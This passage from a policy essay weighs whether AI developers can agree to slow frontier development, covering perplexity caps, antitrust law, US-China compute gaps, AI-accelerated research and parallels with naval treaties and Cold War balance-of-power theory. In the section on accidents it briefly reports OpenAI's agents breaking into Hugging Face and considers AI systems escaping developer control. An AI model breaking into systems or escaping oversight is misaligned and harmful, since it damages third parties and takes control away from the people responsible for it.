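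Pachocki's measure is perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Companies would not cross the first limit until they met a set milestone for monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI also says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, to its competitive disadvantage. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check compliance.

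Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that the companies' scores are not comparable because each company tests its models on its own private code, so a company could appear to be within the limit just because its code is harder to predict. An outside evaluator could solve this by giving every model the same secret test, though the test would lose its value if it leaked.

Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. If companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and rewards the model for good answers. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, so the difference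 arose after pretraining.

Something similar happened with naval limits between the world wars. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits held for more than a decade. But the treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, so countries built more of those, and in 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed to limit them too. Japan resented its smaller allowance and announced in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty.

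The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best historical case against treating the number of parties as decisive. Five great powers slowed an arms race, largely because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. A training run is much easier to hide, so even two AI developers might struggle to reach a similar agreement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicted that getting every leading developer to agree would be hard.

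### Antitrust law

An agreement among AI developers to slow down has the economics of a cartel, and cartels are illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

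The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as moat-digging, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slows the leaders could also protect them from challengers and save them money. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, two firms that care only about profit prefer pacing to racing, so a court could not tell whether a pact was meant for safety by asking whether the companies benefit.

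An agreement among two or three dominant companies is the easiest to keep, but it would also worry an antitrust regulator the most.

The law may be less of an obstacle than the companies suggest. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Sharing test results, for example, is easier to defend than agreeing when to release a product. But a pact on safety tests alone would leave each company free to race, as the White House accord does.

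### Developers outside the agreement

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers. In an exchange reported by Fortune (2026), Sacks predicted that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and that China's open-weight models are closing the gap.

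A single American project with an eight-month lead could stop for about eight months before Chinese developers caught up. If several American companies with the same lead agreed to slow down instead, they would also gain about eight months, however strict the agreement was. At half speed, for example, Chinese developers would catch up after 16 months, and the Americans would have spent those 16 months on work that normally takes eight.

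The agreement would achieve more if Chinese companies depend on American advances, since they would then slow down as well. Limits on chip sales to China, which Amodei wants to keep, would also help by lengthening the American lead. But these limits would make it harder to bring China into an agreement. A country that is behind gains little from an agreement that preserves everyone's position, and even less if another country's export rules keep it behind.

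An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also concludes that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a coordinated pause could work only if leading laboratories in both the United States and China took part under the same conditions, with effective verification. Thezvi's account of the employees' letter includes the similar suggestion that these two countries would be enough to begin with.

Counting governments instead of companies reduces the group to two, the easiest case in the sharing game. A moratorium between them would still face the problems of trust and inspection that Barnett and others describe, and each government would have to control its own developers. So far the two have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. They can use it to warn each other that a system has escaped, but not to learn how fast the other is developing AI.

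## How AI developers differ from great powers

An AI company has a government above it that could order it to slow down, whereas great powers have no higher authority, so an agreement among them lasts only as long as each wants to keep it. This is the largest difference but not the only one, and the differences do not all favor the same number of developers.

### Companies inside countries

Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution paper, describes two simultaneous AI races. About five companies compete with each other, though he allows for as few as two or as many as a dozen, while the United States and China compete as states. The poles are therefore nested, with several labs in each of two countries.

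Deutsch and Singer's count of pairs can show how governments affect competition between AI developers. Four leading American developers and three Chinese ones would make 21 pairs. Nine of these would be between developers in the same country, whose government could enforce a truce. The other twelve would each include an American and a Chinese developer, and nobody could enforce a truce between them. If each government controlled its own developers, the nine domestic races would end and the twelve international ones would become a single contest between the two governments.

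Waltz's condition of anarchy clearly holds between the two states. Ferguson thinks it holds between the American companies too, and compares them to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. The federal office that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top lab may earn. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. An order President Trump signed in June only asks companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

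The Mafia comparison goes too far because AI companies can sign contracts that courts enforce. Crime families could not sue each other over a broken deal, which is one reason they settled disputes by killing people. The Pentagon has also shown that it can punish an AI company that refuses its requests. Washington could regulate the race among American companies but has chosen not to, whereas nobody had the power to regulate the great powers of 1914.

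Great powers have no authority above them, but AI companies could be governed by one. This strengthens the case for several developers, because a government could impose a common limit on the pace of development on five companies as easily as on two. It also weakens arguments that cite Waltz in favor of an industry of two companies, because the advantages he saw in two powers, such as knowing who must resist whom, make up for the lack of such an authority.

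The race between America and China makes it harder to regulate the race between AI companies. Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. A political action committee backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $125 million, and argues that AI rules would let China win. Ferguson concludes that less rivalry between the superpowers would reduce the companies' need to be ruthless. He is probably right about the politics, since a deal with China would remove the best excuse for leaving the companies alone. But it would not end their race, because they also compete for profit.

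### A number that governments can change

Waltz treated the number of great powers as something leaders had to accept, since it changed only through war and decades of uneven growth. Governments can change the number of companies much faster. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. The federal government ran most of the country's railroads from the end of 1917 until 1920, then returned them to their owners. It could likewise merge AI developers, split them up, license a fixed number or take them over, and later reverse the decision.

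Costs may change the number of leading AI developers without anyone deciding to change it. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) estimates that a leading training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030. Developers want about 2.5 times as much computing power each year, and hardware prices are falling much more slowly. Matching the previous generation of models costs about a fortieth as much as a leading training run today, and Matsuoka expects that cost to fall toward $5 million.

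If these estimates are right, there will be fewer leading developers and more developers just behind them. Fewer leaders would find it easier to agree to slow down, but their agreement would not cover the many developers that could afford to copy the previous year's best model, and some of those models may be dangerous enough to worry about. Great powers offer no close parallel, because it has never been cheap for a state to match the power a superpower had a year earlier.

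Matsuoka already calls Meta and xAI "former AI labs" because both are starting to rent out their computing power. That seems premature, since both signed the White House accord in September. But companies can leave the top rank in a few years or go bankrupt. Matsuoka puts a 25 percent chance on a scenario in which AI prices collapse.

If an AI developer failed, its models would still exist. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the last of them did not return to Russia until 1996. The creditors of a bankrupt AI developer would want to sell its model weights to the highest bidder. A government that wants fewer developers would need to decide in advance who may buy the weights.

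A government can also hold every company to a standard without changing the number of companies. Ferguson notes that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. He cites the political scientist Andy Hall's view that such bodies need independent experts, a penalty for staying out, broad membership, and regulators, insurers or courts behind them. The White House accord has no such penalty or legal backing. Cooperation was also easier for the utilities, since most were regional monopolies and gained little when another utility stopped to make repairs, whereas an AI company would gain customers if a competitor paused.

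The US government can decide how many American AI developers there are, but it can only hinder Chinese ones.

### Accidents that a balance does not prevent

Waltz could tolerate overreaction because an arms race need not lead to war. A missile does no harm until somebody launches it, but an AI system can do harm that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A balance of power works by making attackers expect retaliation, but that threat cannot deter an honest mistake, because the developer has not decided to attack anyone.

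The contrast with nuclear weapons is real but easy to exaggerate, because the nuclear arms race also produced accidents. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without exploding. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war was 1 percent a year, the chance over the 44 years of the two-power system was about 36 percent, however well each side deterred the other from a deliberate attack.

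Waltz therefore probably underestimated the danger of overreaction even in the Cold War, the case he knew best. AI makes the problem worse. False alarms of nuclear attack had to pass through people who could doubt them, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control may act before anyone notices.

The risk of accidents weakens the case for two powers more than the other positions, because that case rests on each rival being careful not to provoke the other. Two developers could do that and still be careless with their own systems. Accident risk also weakens Deutsch and Singer's case for many powers, since cross-cutting ties calm quarrels but do not address accidents. It favors anything that reduces haste, such as a common rule or a single project with a long lead, though a single project might not use its lead to be careful.

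A balance of power also does not deter criminals. Governments can deter each other by threatening cities, but a gang that uses a model to attack hospitals may have no known location to threaten. Ferguson wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because some users will misuse them.

### Rivals that share their suppliers

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, and Waltz thought this gave them less to fight about. AI developers, by contrast, depend on their rivals every day. Matsuoka reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has leased its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. The site has more than 200,000 AI chips. SpaceX has signed further leases with Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer.

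The developers also share suppliers further up the supply chain. Three companies make nearly all the specialized memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

AI developers depend on a few suppliers for their chips, which makes an agreement easier to enforce, whatever the number of developers. A government that can influence those suppliers can reach every company that wants to train a leading model with their chips. Great powers could get uranium for their bombs from many places, and the Soviet Union did not depend on an American ally for its warheads.

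But a supplier that everyone needs is also worth fighting over, which is the danger Waltz saw in interdependence. Ferguson thinks China might try to gain control of TSMC without an invasion, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to object. He believes a crisis over Taiwan is much closer than most experts assume. His argument resembles Copeland's, since a China that expects to fall further behind has a reason to act soon. However, China's factories also buy enormous numbers of chips from Taiwan, so China would put its own supply at risk by acting.

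Rival AI developers share methods as well as computing hardware. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. According to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Chinese developers' growing use of this technique could undercut American limits on chip sales. American companies have begun to block it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards.

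That delay is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on American advances and would slow down if the Americans did, though the evidence rests on one unnamed person's account. Blocking distillation weakens this link, because Chinese developers that learn to manage without American models will have no reason to slow down when the Americans do. The United States may therefore have to choose between a longer lead and a rival that slows down when it does.

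### How long a lead lasts

Great powers usually rise and fall over decades. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. AI leads have been much shorter, at least between companies. Anthropic expected others, including foreign developers, to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. By June 2026 Ferguson thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched it. Yet in May Anthropic had urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China.

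China's computing power is the best evidence on whether such a lead is possible, but the size of its gap with the United States depends on what one counts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and finds over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. The count includes data centers that do not run AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) looks only at one of China's largest AI sites and finds a much wider gap. It uses satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units, works out how much power the buildings could use, and estimates how many Huawei chips that power would run. The result is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, one of Nvidia's older AI chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

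In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American one.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| Capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | 43% |
| Computing power in AI clusters, May 2025 | 20% |
| Huawei's Horinger site compared with Colossus 2 | 7% |
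| Huawei's chip output compared with Nvidia's | 4% |

Lind's lower limit for a pole is 17 percent of the leader's GDP. If that limit is applied loosely to these measures, China is a pole by the first two but not by the last two. The third figure has a wide margin of error, but even the top of Cottier and Bye's range, 141,000 H100-equivalents, is about an eighth of Colossus 2. The fourth understates China's position, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips they bought earlier or rent abroad.

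The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's data on AI sites, projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Huawei's usable memory should go from 73 times less than Nvidia's in 2026 to 11 times less in 2028. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times, so the overall gap would only about halve. China's strength is electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think could help it narrow the AI gap, but more electricity helps only if there are chips to use it.

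American policy affects the gap too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In November the Commerce Department restricted access instead, requiring licenses for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes this as part of a wider crackdown by the government and American developers.

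The Chinese company Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power, The Business Times reports. If each release brought as much progress as before, Moonshot would then advance at half its old pace and fall another six months behind each year. But Chinese developers may also use their chips better when they are scarce. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said it matched models about three to four times as large.

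### When AI speeds up the leader

A developer's lead would work differently if AI did much of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on this. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

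The effect of faster progress on a lead depends on whether the followers speed up too. If a leader is eight months ahead and both sides double their pace, the follower needs only four months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead halves in calendar time. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year it is ahead by 20 months of work at the follower's pace.

METR's figures do not show which case applies. On a broad index of benchmarks, METR found that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the figure was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR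 studied only Anthropic, so it could not say how much AI is speeding up other developers.

The superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space without learning how to build a better missile. In AI, evidence of how far ahead a developer is may help its rivals catch up. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". An agreement that depends on measuring leads is therefore harder to check.

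Short leads weaken the case for having one developer, because the leader would have little time to pause, and they support the expectation that several will survive. But if the leader keeps accelerating while others do not, a field of several developers, or even two, may be temporary. The history of great powers has no precedent for a lead that grows by itself, since a larger economy did not make Britain or the United States grow faster every year.

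### From a lead in AI to military dominance

Much of the fear of falling behind in AI rests on the assumption that the best AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Recent wars give some reason to doubt this. The American economy is more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet the United States withdrew in 2021 and left the Taliban in power. Most wars are limited, meaning that governments commit only the resources they think the goal is worth, and better technology does not change how much voters care about that goal.

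The war on Iran is a more direct test, because American forces used AI heavily. The Pentagon says it struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days, with Palantir's software and Anthropic's Claude helping to choose them. Ferguson points out that this speed used up weapons that will take many months to replace. The speed did not give the US Navy the minesweepers and escorts it needed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz with acceptable losses.

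These examples are a poor guide to superintelligence, which might disarm a rival in a way no human planner has thought of. But the shortage of munitions suggests that an AI lead becomes a military one only if it lasts long enough for factories to turn better designs into weapons. If that took three years and the lead lasted eight months, the rival would have similar AI long before the weapons arrived. The argument fails if the leader can use AI to win without newly manufactured weapons, most plausibly through cyberattacks.

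If superior AI would not bring dominance, a single project would be less dangerous than its critics think and less useful than its supporters think, and two or more developers could tolerate each other's leads. Governments may not believe this, though, and a state that expects to lose everything has the same reason to strike first whether or not it is right. Ferguson thinks news reports almost certainly exaggerated the role of AI in the Iran war but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries.

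Ferguson thinks China should want an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He concedes that the Soviet Union would not seriously discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviets rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. He does not explain why Chinese leaders would reason differently.

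### The "AI Cold War" and the structural reply

Some scholars object to comparing the AI race to the Cold War at all. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications on the phrase and traces it to a 2018 article in *Wired*. Critics in these works say the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, much as American officials in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. They also say it helps technology companies avoid regulation, damages research cooperation, and obscures countries other than the United States and China.

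The charge of exaggeration has proved only partly right. One source in the review counted 61 notable American AI models and 15 Chinese ones, while Segal found a smaller gap for 2024. Chinese models have since come within months of the American ones, so critics who dismissed China as a competitor were wrong about the models, though the gap in computing power is still very large. The complaint about other countries is stronger, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea train few leading models but supply chips, machines and memory that every developer needs.

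Waltz's followers have a good reply to much of this. In their view, anarchy makes states compete, whatever journalists call the competition. This reasoning does not depend on armies or territory, so it also applies to companies. If several developers compete and nobody enforces rules between them, each has to worry about what the others will do, even if they share suppliers and could merge. He and Heeks do not deny that such structural pressures exist.

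But this reply depends entirely on whether an enforcer exists, and for companies that is a political choice. If talk of a cold war persuades Congress not to regulate American developers, it helps create the conditions in which they behave like rival states. Talk can change less between the American and Chinese governments, because no world authority exists to regulate them. Even so, the two countries fought each other in Korea, worked together against the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and then traded heavily for decades, all under the same anarchy. We therefore can't predict from anarchy alone whether they will race or cooperate on AI.
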